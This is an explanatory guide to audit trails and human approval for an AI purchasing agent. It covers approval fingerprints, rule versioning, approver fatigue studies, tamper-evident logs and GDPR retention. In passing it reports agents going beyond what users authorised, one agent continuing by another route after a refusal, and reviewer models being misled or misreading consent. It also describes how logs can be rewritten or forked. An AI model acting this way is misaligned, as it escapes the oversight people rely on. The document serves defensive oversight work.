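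An auditor can infer little from an agent's reasoning not mentioning an influence. Suppose a hidden sentence influences 100 of 1,000 orders, and the reasoning mentions it in 25 of those 100 and in none of the other 900. Of the 975 orders whose reasoning doesn't mention the sentence, it influenced 75, or 7.7%, compared with the 10% the auditor would have estimated before reading any of the reasoning.

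A reliably captured chain of thought proves that the model produced certain words before it acted, but not that those words caused the action, that nothing else influenced it, or that the order followed the spending rule. To check the spending rule, the auditor needs the amount, the approval and the decision in the action record. If she suspects that a sentence in the supplier's quote influenced the agent, engineers can run the task many times with and without that sentence and compare the choices, provided the company kept the quote the agent read.

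## Recording approvals, overrides, shutdowns and rule changes

The action record for the scanner order shows that version 7 of the purchasing rules allowed the order because of approval gov-0087. The head of purchasing gave that approval. Other people had set the EUR 5,000 limit, released version 7 and chosen the agent's model, and a different choice by any of them could have changed the outcome. Logs of agents' actions rarely contain such decisions. Microsoft's toolkit, for example, lists six types of event, including successful tool calls, blocked calls and policy violations, but none for a human approval, an override or a rule change.

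### What to record about each kind of decision

Every governance record should show who made the decision and in what role, when, what it applies to, the reason, and when it expires. The other fields depend on the kind of decision:

| Decision | Example | Additional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or refusal | The head of purchasing approves the EUR 7,200 order | The exact order, what he saw, how long he had to answer, when he opened the request |
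| Override | The finance director lets through one order that the rules denied | The rule and the decision she set aside, and her authority to do so |
| Shutdown or rollback | An engineer stops the agent after it orders from the wrong supplier | What prompted it, which tasks were under way, which actions the company reversed, who may restart the agent |
| Exception | For two weeks, the warehouse may order up to EUR 8,000 without approval | The rule, the agents and purchases covered, any substitute control |
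| Risk acceptance | The rules leave out card payments because the agent has no card | The gap, the possible loss, the change that would end the acceptance |
| Rule change | The limit rises from EUR 5,000 to EUR 10,000 | Old and new text, reviewers, test results, activation time, how to go back |

An override changes a rule's result for one action after the rule has been applied, while an exception changes the result in advance for a group of actions. If the finance director overrides the same rule ten times in a month, the company probably needs an exception or a better rule.

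Expiry dates matter most for exceptions, because an exception without one is in effect a rule change that nobody tested. A risk acceptance should end on a set date or when the reason for it no longer applies, whichever comes first. A shutdown shouldn't expire, because a timer could restart the agent before anyone has fixed the fault.

Requiring a written reason is useful for overrides and exceptions, where someone departs from the rules. For routine approvals, approvers mostly write "ok", so a short list of reasons with optional comments will probably give the auditor more information.

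### How the head of purchasing approves the scanners

The approval of the EUR 7,200 order takes five steps:

1. At 10:14:05, the gateway holds the order and writes the action record act-0412. It calculates a fingerprint of the exact order and sends both to the approval software.
2. The head of purchasing opens the request at 10:30:50.
3. He approves it under his own login at 10:32:38, and the approval software writes gov-0087.
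4. The gateway calculates the fingerprint again, this time from the order it is about to send, and compares it with the one in the approval. It also checks that the approval is unused and still valid.
5. At 10:32:41, the gateway marks the approval as used, writes act-0417 and sends the order.

The approval record could look like this:

```json
{
  "record_id": "gov-0087",
  "kind": "approval",
  "held_order": "act-0412",
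  "decided_by": {"person": "employee-1007", "role": "head-of-purchasing"},
  "requested_at": "2026-06-02T10:14:05Z",
  "answer_due": "2026-06-02T16:00:00Z",
  "opened_at": "2026-06-02T10:30:50Z",
  "decided_at": "2026-06-02T10:32:38Z",
  "answer": "yes",
  "reason": "replacement_equipment",
  "screen_shown": {"copy": "screen-0087", "fingerprint": "51be90..."},
  "order_fingerprint": "c83f17...",
  "expires_at": "2026-06-02T18:00:00Z",
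  "uses_allowed": 1
}
```

The evidence Koch lists for this control would show that the head of purchasing approved the order, but not what he knew at the time, so the example also refers to a saved copy of the screen.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an approval screen show a plain-language summary of the action, how easily the company could undo it, the agent's reasons, and what happens if nobody answers. The screen should also let the reviewer modify the action as well as approve or reject it. If the head of purchasing cuts the order to eight scanners, the gateway should treat the result as a new order with its own fingerprint.

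An unanswered request also needs a record. Jing's control system treats a request as refused if nobody answers within a fixed time, and it doesn't attribute the refusal to any individual. This is better than recording that the head of purchasing refused an order he never opened.

### Tying the approval to one exact order

Let $x$ be the order that the gateway is about to send and $H(x)$ its fingerprint. An approval $g$ contains a fingerprint $h_g$ and an expiry time $e_g$. At time $t$, the approval covers the order only if

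$$H(x) = h_g \quad\text{and}\quad t \le e_g \quad\text{and}\quad g \text{ is unused.}$$

If any condition fails, the gateway leaves the approval out of its request to the rule engine. Rule 2 then holds the order until a new answer arrives.

| Order that reaches the gateway | Result |
|---|---|
| The approved order, at 10:32:41 | Goes through |
| The same order with the amount raised to EUR 7,800 | Held, because the fingerprint differs |
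| The same order with a different supplier | Held, because the fingerprint differs |
| The approved order again, at 10:40 | Held, because the approval is used |
| The approved order, first sent the next morning | Held, because the approval has expired |

The fingerprint has to cover everything that affects what the company gets and pays. If it leaves out the delivery address, an agent could get approval to order scanners for the warehouse and then have them sent elsewhere.

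Jing tested 31 attacks that altered an approved action or misused an approval. Checking the approved file again immediately before running it raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. In Jing's design, the software that carries out the action also records that the approval has been used. If a separate component did the recording and crashed before recording the use, the agent could use the approval again.

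Looser approvals can be misunderstood. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that reviews the proposed actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly treated an earlier request or approval as consent. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Comparing fingerprints avoids this mistake because it requires no interpretation.

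*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that some coding agents let a user approve a type of action for a whole session. In purchasing, the company should record "allow orders for the rest of this session" as an exception, with a maximum total. One software practitioner interviewed for the study had refused several requests, only for the agent to continue by another approach. A refusal should therefore specify whether it covers only this order or any purchase of scanners, so that a path rule can block the second attempt.

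### Raising the limit to EUR 10,000

Later in June, the head of purchasing notices that most of his requests are for orders between EUR 5,000 and EUR 10,000, so he proposes raising the limit to EUR 10,000. A mistake in a rule can affect far more than one order. Uber reports in *Adding Determinism and Safety to Uber IAM Policy Changes* that an accidental change to the access rules of one critical service prevented Uber Eats customers from modifying their orders.

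The proposal contains the old and new rules, the reason and the expected effect. The finance director, who owns the rule, decides whether the company wants the higher limit. An engineer who didn't write the new code then checks that it matches her decision. The company needs both reviews because the finance director may not know Rego and the engineer has no authority over spending.

The next step is to test the change. The number 5000 appears in all three Rego rules. If the author changes it only in rule 1, an unapproved order for EUR 7,200 matches both rule 1 (allow) and rule 2 (escalate), and the engine returns an error. If the author changes rules 2 and 3 but not rule 1, the same order matches no rule and the engine denies it. A test with this order would catch either mistake, and tests at EUR 10,000 and EUR 10,001 would check the new boundary.

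Open Policy Agent distributes rules and data in a package called a *bundle*. According to Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, a bundle can include a revision, which is text that identifies the release, such as "purchasing-8". The field is optional, so the company should refuse to release a bundle without it. The release software then signs the bundle with a private key, using the command described in ManKier's *opa-sign*. An engine configured to check signatures will reject the bundle if it has changed since signing. The rule's author shouldn't hold the key, or one person could release a rule without either review.

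Version 8 is due to take effect at 06:00 on 1 July. Copies of the engine may load it at slightly different times, so the record should include when each copy started using it as well as the planned time. The company must also decide what to do with orders that are awaiting approval when the version changes. If the gateway checks a waiting EUR 7,200 order again under version 8, rule 1 allows it without an answer from the head of purchasing.

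If the new limit in version 8 causes problems, an engineer can release the version 7 text again as version 9, since reusing the number 7 would give two separate periods the same label. Restoring the old limit doesn't cancel any orders, so the rollback record should link to the purchases made under version 8 that version 7 would have held.

### Finding the rule that applied

Suppose an auditor finds a EUR 7,200 order that nobody approved. The order broke the rules if the agent placed it on 30 June, but not if the agent placed it on 2 July. If the agent placed it around 06:00 on 1 July, the time may not be enough to tell whether it complied, because two copies of the engine could have been using different versions of the rules.

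A decision log that includes the rule version lets an auditor identify which version applied to a decision. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* lists the fields that the engine can report for each decision, including the policy bundle's revision at the time, the input, the result and a unique identifier. If the revision is "purchasing-8", the auditor can find the rule-change record for it, and from there the text of the rule, the people who approved it and the tests it passed.

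This log can have gaps because engineers can set the engine to drop decisions that match a filter, or any beyond a certain number per second. Filtering out every "allow" would save space, but it would also remove the record of the order the auditor is asking about. Engineers can also erase sensitive fields. The log then lists which fields are missing, but if the amount is erased, nobody can rerun the spending rule.

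### Replaying past requests under the new rule

Before releasing version 8, the company can run recent requests through both versions and compare the answers. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* does this for access permissions, using attempts from the last 90 days. It reruns those attempts under the current rules instead of relying on the recorded decisions, because other rules may have changed since. Uber's simulator works the same way and typically takes about 30 seconds. It starts automatically when someone removes a permission, since removals can cause outages. Loosening a spending limit is at least as risky as tightening it, so the company should replay requests before either change.

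Suppose the procurement agent proposed 400 orders in the last 90 days. The company replays each one as it first arrived, before any approval:

| Task total including the order | Orders | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to EUR 5,000 | 350 | Allow | Allow |
| Above EUR 5,000, up to EUR 10,000 | 31 | Escalate | Allow |
| Above EUR 10,000 | 19 | Escalate | Escalate |

The head of purchasing would have received 19 requests instead of 50. The governance records show that he approved 29 of the 31 affected orders and refused two. The finance director should look at those two before deciding whether to raise the limit. If one was a duplicate order for EUR 8,900, she may want to add a separate check for duplicates first.

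A replay can't predict how people and agents will respond to the new rule. A manager who used to keep her orders under EUR 5,000 to avoid the wait may start placing larger ones. The recorded requests also depend on the old decisions. If the duplicate had gone through, the warehouse would have had less money left, and some later orders might never have happened.

Missing facts also limit what simulators can test. Google Cloud's simulator returns "unknown" for permissions with conditions attached, and it fails if there are more than 5,000 access logs to replay. Uber's simulator mainly stores distinct combinations of who did what to which resource so that it can access them quickly, and it may lack the attributes that some rules depend on. Neither is built to replay a rule about order amounts, so a company that wants to do that has to keep the full input to each decision, including the running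 total.

### Changes that leave the rules untouched

An agent's behavior can also change while its rules stay the same. When the three models Jing tested judged harmless tasks under identical instructions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash required confirmation 62.7% of the time and Claude Opus 5 required it 28.0% of the time. A company that replaced one with the other could see its approval requests more than double or fall by more than half, depending on which model it switched to.

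A new sentence in the agent's standing instructions, such as "prefer suppliers who deliver within two days", can shift orders from one supplier to another. A new tool for buying subscriptions may let the agent spend in ways the rules don't cover. The company should therefore write a governance record for every change of model, instructions or tool list. The record should include fingerprints of the old and new versions, the reason for the change and the person who approved it.

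Engineers can measure the effect of such a change by giving the old and new agents the same tasks in a test system and comparing their orders. They should run each task several times, since the same model can behave differently from run to run. Replaying old requests through the rule engine won't reveal the effect, because the new agent may make different requests.

Vendors can make changes of this kind too. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that, from 14 August, new sessions on several plans would have a model review risky actions by default instead of asking the user about each one. Customers who had fixed their own default kept it, and enterprise customers initially had to opt in. In the new mode, Claude Code ignores users' broadest permissions, such as one to run any Python program, without changing the settings file. An auditor who compared the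 settings files from July and September might find no difference, although both the approver and the effective permissions had changed. Administrators can avoid this by fixing the mode for the whole company and recording that choice.

### Whether an approval record shows more than a click

Even a complete approval record may show only that someone clicked "yes". Automation bias could lead the head of purchasing, for example, to approve whatever the agent proposes.

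Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But in a test with 1,053 paid software testers, researchers replaced the text of one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands.

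Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the automated alternative. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. The head of purchasing is responsible for real money and gets less than one request per working day, so fatigue should affect him less. Still, most testers missed the command even early in a session, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation.

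Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 real-world reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But the agents' code may have improved, and the study didn't measure its quality directly.

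The same study shows why response time is a poor measure of how carefully people review requests. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer in a queue. The approval record for the scanners therefore includes when the head of purchasing opened the request. He had it open for 108 seconds. That doesn't prove he read it, but a time of two seconds would strongly suggest that he didn't.

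Approval requests that give too little information make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge. Such requests typically showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) likewise found that most approval requests in commercial products consist of a raw command on one line. A request to approve a purchase order would be nearly as hard to judge if it showed only "create_purchase_order, S-118, 7200".

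### Fewer and better-chosen requests

One response is to ask people for approval less often. OpenAI did this for its coding agent, Codex, by having a separate agent review actions outside a restricted environment. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions. Without the reviewing agent, 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those, so three reached the user.

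The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent went too far. But testers also misled it into approving commands, and OpenAI doesn't treat it as a guarantee. The reviewer couldn't replace the head of purchasing, because the company's policy requires a person to approve large orders.

Fewer approval requests don't necessarily lead to better answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding travel insurance for $12 or reading private messages.

 

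| Who decided | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 60% |
| A model, which referred some actions to the user | 10.0 | 46.1% | 54% |
| The user's own standing rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules received fewer approval requests than people who decided every action, but they approved a larger share of the actions they hadn't asked for. They set 81.4% of their rules to "ask me", which mostly postponed the decision. Yan treats the comparison of approval rates as exploratory, and some of the actions were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. The result is still evidence against judging an approval system by how few requests it makes.

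What people have to approve may matter more than how often they have to approve it. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the difference is surely that rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to steer the work. But a plan also gives the reviewer more to judge than a single request does. If the head of purchasing reviewed a month's planned equipment purchases together, two similar orders for scanners would be easier to notice.

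### Sampling and seeded test orders

A company can also check the quality of approvals directly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends examining how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, what the screen shows them about the consequences, and how well they judged a sample of cases. For the sample, a second person could judge some past orders without knowing the first reviewer's decision.

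Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. A long run is a reason to look at the orders, but by itself it is weak evidence that the reviewer was careless. If 97 in 100 large orders deserve approval, a reviewer who judges every order correctly still has about a 40% chance of approving the next 30 in a row, since $0.97^{30} \approx 0.40$.

Test orders mixed in with real ones give more direct evidence. The gateway blocks them whether or not the head of purchasing approves them. Each should contain a material error, such as a price ten times the quote. The approval software should label the order as a test in the governance record but not on his screen, and leave it out of spending totals.

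Passing a few tests doesn't establish that an approver is reliable. If he catches all ten of ten seeded orders, his true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, because someone with that rate would catch all ten about 5% of the time. Ten tests take most of a year at one a month. Failures are informative sooner. If he approves three of the first four seeded orders, the company should stop relying on his approval as a control and find out whether the cause is the screen, his workload or the kind of order he receives. Until the company fixes the cause, the agent is in practice spending above the limit without an effective human check.

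## Keeping the records complete, unaltered and lawful to hold

An approver who wrongly approves a test order has a reason to want the record changed, and so does an engineer who released a faulty rule. After an expensive mistake, the whole company may have a reason too. The audit trail is useful as evidence only if an outsider can tell whether someone has altered it. The company must also be legally allowed to keep the trail, because it contains employees' names, decisions and working habits.

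### Who might alter a record

| Who | How they might do it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Deletes or rewrites lines in a file it can reach | A separate recorder, such as the gateway, whose files the agent can't write to |
| An intruder on the logging machine | Rewrites old entries to hide the break-in | Keys that change after every entry, and copies on another machine |
| An administrator | Edits the log and recalculates its hashes | Signing keys that someone else controls, and write-once storage |
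| The company itself | Has everyone involved cooperate in a rewrite | Evidence in the hands of an outsider |

Evidence in outside hands helps against all four, but it protects only the records that existed when the company sent it out.

### A hash chain with three records

A hash function, written $H$, calculates the fingerprint of any piece of data. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 32 bytes, and nobody has found two different inputs that give the same result. In a *hash chain*, each record's hash covers both the record and the hash before it:

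$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is record $i$, the sign $\parallel$ joins two pieces of data end to end, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. The table applies the formula to the scanner purchase, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. In the middle record, someone has changed the approver from the head of purchasing to the finance director.

| $i$ | Record | Stored hash | Hash recalculated from the start after the change |
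|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | act-0412: the gateway holds the EUR 7,200 order | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | gov-0087: the head of purchasing approves it | b940 | 61aa |
| 3 | act-0417: the gateway lets the order through | 2fd8 | e05c |

The check fails at record 2 because the changed text produces the hash 61aa, but the log contains b940. If the forger replaces b940 with 61aa, record 2 passes but record 3 fails, because its hash depends on record 2's.

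The forger can then replace 2fd8 with e05c. The formula contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole log can recalculate every hash after the change and produce a chain as valid as the original. Deleting records from the end is even easier. Without act-0417, the first two records still form a valid chain, in which the company approved an order but never placed it.

### Keys, signatures and outside anchors

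One answer is to make the hash depend on a secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on ten-entry logs with five kinds of tampering, including changing a field, removing the middle entry and swapping entries. The check caught all 500 attempts. This result was almost guaranteed, because the attacker never had the key and none of the attacks cut off the end of the log.

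To check a keyed hash, an auditor needs the same secret key as the recorder, so she could also forge entries. A digital signature avoids this because the recorder signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Who holds the private or secret key matters more than which method the company picks. In an example from Microsoft's *Audit Logging & Compliance* tutorial, the logging program receives the secret key, so an administrator who controls the program could rewrite the log and sign it again. A separate team could instead run a small signing service that never signs two different records with the same sequence number, so the administrator would need help from someone on that team to rewrite the log and re-sign it.

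Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey worked out in the 1990s what to do when an intruder captures the logging machine, key included. In the scheme of Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the machine replaces its key after each entry:

$$A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$$

It then destroys $A_j$. Hashing works in only one direction, so an intruder who finds the current key at 11:00 can't work out the one that protected the scanner order at 10:32. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key, $A_0$, and can use it to recalculate all the others and check the log. The intruder can still delete old entries, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion at the next contact.

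Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that after a break-in, the intruder controls what the machine logs. Cryptography can reveal deletions, but preventing them requires a medium that nobody can overwrite, such as the write-once disks or paper printouts they suggest. The scheme also doesn't protect against a company that owns both machines, because that company has $A_0$.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log within the operator's own control may reveal tampering but still requires trust in the operator. To reduce that reliance, the company has to *anchor* the log, which means regularly sending its latest hash to an outsider. If the company sends its auditor "3 records, 2fd8" at noon, a rebuilt chain ending in e05c won't match, and neither will a chain of two records. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, states that only such an anchor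 can expose a privileged user's rewrite of the entire log.

An anchor can be an email to the auditor, an entry in a public log, a blockchain transaction or a timestamp, in which a timestamping authority signs the hash together with the time. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed mandates on agents, prefers *qualified* timestamps from a provider under EU supervision. EU law presumes that data with such a timestamp is intact, so whoever disputes the record has to show otherwise. This gives a European company stronger evidence in court than a technically equivalent anchor without the presumption.

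### Proving one record without showing the rest

To check a single record against an anchored hash, the auditor needs every later record up to the anchor, including other people's purchases. A *Merkle tree* removes this need. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. For four records:

$$\text{root} = H\big(H(h_a \parallel h_b) \parallel H(h_c \parallel h_d)\big)$$

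To prove that record $b$ is in the tree, the company gives the auditor the record, $h_a$ and the combined hash of $c$ and $d$. The auditor calculates $h_b$, combines it with these two hashes and checks that the result matches the anchored root, all without learning anything about the other three records.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$, a proof for about a million records takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

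The agent systems of 2026 borrow this from older work. *Right to History* (2026) credits Crosby and Wallach's 2009 design for tamper-evident logs, which needed a proof of only 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events. It also credits Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Those logs provide membership proofs and also *consistency proofs*, which show that a later version of the log begins with the earlier version unchanged. An auditor who kept June's root could use such a proof in September to check that June's records had not changed, without rereading them.

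A membership proof can't show that something is absent, so an auditor checking the log for orders without an approval still has to search the records.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine all these parts in one prototype of about 1,500 lines of code. It would handle the scanner order as follows:

1. The recorder intercepts the tool call and writes down eight groups of facts: the proposed action, the rule check, the approval, what ran, what changed, the information the agent used, the software versions and the delegation. It leaves out the model's reasoning.
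2. It encrypts these contents and stores them separately. A short record with their hash goes into a hash chain.
3. After every 100 events, it builds a Merkle tree. The group of events is called an epoch. The tree's root, $M_t$, joins a chain of its own, $R_t = H(M_t \parallel R_{t-1})$, so a missing epoch leaves a visible break.
4. It publishes $R_t$ on a public blockchain, with a pointer to the previous one. None of the order's contents go there.

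Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes in total. A plain log took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the paper presents figures close to the totals as the added overhead. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder was closing an epoch and signing a transaction. Neither the delay nor the storage would be noticeable when processing a purchase order.

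Publishing costs depend on the blockchain and on how often the recorder publishes to it. The table shows the projected cost of anchoring 100,000 events on Ethereum and on a cheaper network built on top of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work in 100 test transactions and assumed the prices.

| Events per epoch | Longest wait for an anchor at one event a second | Ethereum | Cheaper network |
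|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The wait matters because someone who takes over the machine can still rewrite any records the machine hasn't anchored. The procurement agent produces far fewer than one event a second. With 400 orders in 90 days and four tool calls per order, it makes about 18 calls a day, so an epoch of 100 events would stay open for more than five days. The company should close an epoch every hour, however few events it contains. This would cost about $20 a year at the paper's prices for the cheaper network.

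To test detection, the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions per attack, including the last two entries:

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

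There were no false alarms. The chain missed tampering with the last entry, because this design stores each entry's hash in the entry after it. The Merkle tree detected it by storing the hash separately, but the attacker here did not alter the stored hashes. An administrator who controls the machine could rebuild the tree as easily as the chain.

A fork is a log that splits into two versions, each valid by itself. The company could show its auditor the version in which the head of purchasing approved the scanners and show the supplier the version in which he refused. Only comparing the versions with the published root exposes the fork.

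The 100% figures show that the software matches its mathematical design, but they come from artificial event streams and a handful of positions, not from skilled people trying to defeat it. Detecting that someone cut off the end of the log after a break-in also requires a copy kept elsewhere. If the encrypted contents are lost, the blockchain can prove that a record existed but not what it contained.

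Most companies don't need the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and they accept that a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where both sides agree on one. They didn't test their system against either. The blockchain is worth having when a buyer's agent has a dispute with an unfamiliar company's agent and the two companies never agreed on a third party to trust.

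### Records that vanish without tampering

A trail can lose records through ordinary bad luck. Jing had several programs write to one log file at the same time and counted what was missing afterwards:

| Programs writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Another 12 lines were damaged partway through. The system gave no warning of the losses. In the main tests, where actions came one at a time, the same system had recorded every step.

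The likely cause is that adding a record takes several steps. A program finds the end of the file, writes its text there and leaves the operating system to move it to disk. If two programs find the same end, one overwrites the other's record. If a program writes its record in pieces, another's text can land in the middle. Jing's remedy, which fits this explanation, combines a lock that allows one writer at a time, a single write per record, and an instruction to the operating system to store the data on disk before the program continues. With these changes, no records were lost in any repetition with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

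The scanner purchase depends on at least three records: the held order, the approval and the final order. If records were lost at random, at least one of the three would be missing in about 26% of purchases with two competing writers ($1 - 0.9034^3$), and in about 68% with eight. Procurement agents write much less often than the writers in a stress test, so real losses should be rarer, but they would also be harder to notice.

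A hash chain doesn't reveal a record that never reached the file, because the next record links to the last one written and the chain is still valid. Chaining also creates a problem when two programs read the same last hash, because they will write two records with the same predecessor. Agent Flight Recorder avoids both problems by sending everything through a single writer. The gateway can also number each record before sending it, so that a jump from 0416 to 0418 shows that record 0417 is missing.

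The software that reads the log also needs checking. Jing's software skipped damaged lines without a warning, so somebody had to count the damaged lines separately to learn that the log was incomplete.

Records take comparatively little storage. At 512 bytes each, a million take about half a gigabyte, although copies of quotes and approval screens take much more. Auditors mostly want old entries, which can be slow to find. In a log of 50,000 lines, looking up the oldest entry took 676 milliseconds, and still took 228 milliseconds after an improvement that made looking up recent entries almost instant. An index would fix this.

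### Whether to block an action that can't be recorded

The gateway writes its decision before it forwards an order, so it can detect a failed write before the order goes out. If the write fails, the gateway should hold any action that commits money or is hard to undo, because the audit trail is supposed to rule out unrecorded actions such as an order for EUR 7,200.

The same strictness would be excessive for a catalogue search, which the gateway can let through while it saves the record somewhere temporary. It would be dangerous for a shutdown. A full disk must not prevent an engineer from stopping the agent, and she can write the record by hand afterwards.

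If actions are blocked whenever their records can't be written, one failed disk can stop all purchasing, and an attacker can cause the same stoppage by filling the disk. A second place to write records reduces both risks. Losing the connection to the anchoring service is less serious, since the records still exist. Agent Flight Recorder lets actions continue in that case, which leaves the records unprotected for longer. The company should set a limit on this period, perhaps a day, after which large orders wait.

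If the gateway crashes, the log needs an entry for the gap. Sharif's draft requires the agent to insert an error record when it resumes, so that a reader can distinguish a crash from a period of inactivity.

### A perfect chain can contain false entries

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log written by a coding agent's harness, then made the harness record the model's output incorrectly. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the log after the harness wrote it.

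Records can be incomplete even when nobody falsifies them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the unmodified software rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. That or a similar omission affected 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

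Better cryptography can't solve this, as Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves with a short argument. Imagine two possible months of June:

- The agent places two orders, both with approval, and logs both.
- The agent places the same two orders and logs both. It also orders EUR 7,200 of scanners without approval, and that order never reaches the log.

The log is identical in both months, as are its signatures, chain and anchors, which all pass verification. Any test that reads only this log must give the same answer for both months, so it can never soundly conclude that every order had approval. One unapproved order, however, is enough to refute that claim, provided the record of approvals is complete.

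*Mandato* therefore claims too much when it says that an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity" without trusting the operator. The auditor can verify that nobody has changed or removed an entry that a checkpoint already covers, but not that every action has an entry.

A second record from a different source helps reveal alterations. In tests by Dai and colleagues, comparing the harness's log with a record kept outside it exposed 64 of 66 alterations. The company could rewrite its own second record too, but sometimes there is a copy it doesn't control. For one set of runs, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched their outside record byte for byte.

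Each additional record is also another place where personal data can leak. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields needed for the check, and that access and retention be limited.

### Personal data, secrets and employee monitoring

The trail for one scanner order identifies the warehouse manager and the head of purchasing. It may include the manager's original message, a salesperson's phone number in the quote and a copy of the approval screen. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies even if the trail uses employee numbers instead of names, because the company can match the numbers to people. The company needs a lawful purpose, may collect only what that purpose requires and keep it only as long as necessary.

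The arguments of a tool call can also contain passwords and access tokens. Auditors don't need them, and they are hard to remove from a tamper-evident log, so the gateway should strip them out before it writes the record.

The approval record also lets the company monitor an employee. It shows that the head of purchasing had the request open for 108 seconds, and over a year the records show how often he says yes, how quickly, and which test orders he missed. The company needs this information to know whether his approval works as a control, but a manager could also use it in the purchasing head's performance review. It's better to settle in writing, in advance, which uses the company permits. In Germany, a company with a works council needs the council's agreement to use software that can monitor employees' behaviour.

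### Retention against erasure

Suppose the warehouse manager leaves and asks the company to erase her data. The GDPR gives her that right, but the exceptions include data the company must keep by law and data it needs for legal claims. The accounting rules, which set much longer retention periods, cover the invoice for the scanners. They may not cover her chat with the assistant, and they almost certainly don't cover the 108 seconds.

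A single retention period for the whole record is therefore a mistake. The company could keep the order, the approver's identity and the rule version for as long as it keeps its accounts. It could keep the quote and the screen copy until the audit for that year is closed, and the opening times for a few months.

Deleting a field from a hash chain looks the same as tampering with it. Sharif proposes a *tombstone*, an entry that replaces the deleted record and states when and why the deletion happened. The next record's hash no longer matches, so the tombstone also contains the original hash, which lets the checking software accept the break. But anyone who can write tombstones, including a dishonest company, can delete an embarrassing order and cite the GDPR as the reason. Each deletion should therefore have its own governance record, with a second person's approval. The system in *aiAuthZ*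 at least adds every deletion to the chain as an event.

### Keeping the contents out of the chain

It's cleaner to build the chain so that deletion never touches it. The contents $m$ go into a separate store along with a random key $k$, and the chain contains only a keyed hash of them:

$$c = \text{HMAC}_k(m)$$

HMAC is a standard way of combining a key with a hash function. While the company keeps the contents $m$ and the key $k$, an auditor can check that $m$ matches the HMAC output $c$. Once the company deletes both $m$ and $k$, $c$ is a meaningless string, but the chain still passes verification.

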